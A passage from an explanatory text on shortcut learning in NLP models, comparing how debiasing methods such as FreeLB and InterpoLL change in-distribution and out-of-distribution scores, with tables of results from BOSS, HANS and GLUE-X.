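Of the two models, ELECTRA-base is slightly better on the NLI tests but 11 points worse on the tests for models trained on MRPC, although their scores on MRPC itself differ by only 0.1 points.

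Comparisons between a remedy and ordinary fine-tuning are usually of this kind, because most remedies leave in-distribution accuracy about the same or slightly lower. The line then predicts little or no gain on any test, and a gain on one test does not guarantee a gain on the next. For example, Liu and colleagues' debiased models improved on HANS but not on most other tests. The BOSS results for FreeLB, the word-vector defence, are another example. The table shows the change in score compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

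| Task | In-distribution | First test | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | +0.5 | +0.6 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Toxic language | −1.5 | +6.1 | −1.6 | −0.9 |
| NLI | +0.4 | −0.1 | +3.9 | +0.3 |
| Finding names | +0.2 | −2.4 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Reading comprehension | +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.1 |

FreeLB was the most successful of the five methods that Yuan and colleagues tried, yet for every task it raised some out-of-distribution scores and lowered others. Some of these changes were only a tenth of a point, which is too small to matter. On toxic language, however, FreeLB gained 6.1 points on the comments altered by an attack and did slightly worse on the other two tests.

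Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, compared gains on HANS and GLUE-X directly. They applied four debiasing methods to BERT-base, three earlier ones that don't require a known cue and their own, InterpoLL. InterpoLL finds training examples that a small model gets wrong, which are likely to go against the shortcuts, and mixes their internal vectors into those of easier examples with the same label.

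| Method | MNLI | HANS | GLUE-X tests for MNLI | GLUE-X average, six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.9 | 62.4 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Minimax | 83.5 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 69.9 |
| Weak learner | 83.8 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| RNF | 83.6 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 |
| InterpoLL | 84.6 | 75.6 | 71.5 | 72.4 |

The earlier methods gained 7.5 to 10 points on HANS but at most 1.5 on the GLUE-X tests for MNLI, and 0.6 or less on the average. Minimax and the weak learner did almost equally well on HANS, but only Minimax improved noticeably on the other NLI tests.

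InterpoLL is the most encouraging case, because it improved the out-of-distribution score on all six tasks while losing only 0.3 points on MNLI. However, the method's inventors produced these figures, and they did not report the spread between runs for the GLUE-X scores. Other people's results may differ considerably, as the weak-learner method gained 9.4 points on HANS in their experiments, compared with 0.8 in Alavi's. InterpoLL also gained 13 points on HANS but less than three on the other NLI tests.
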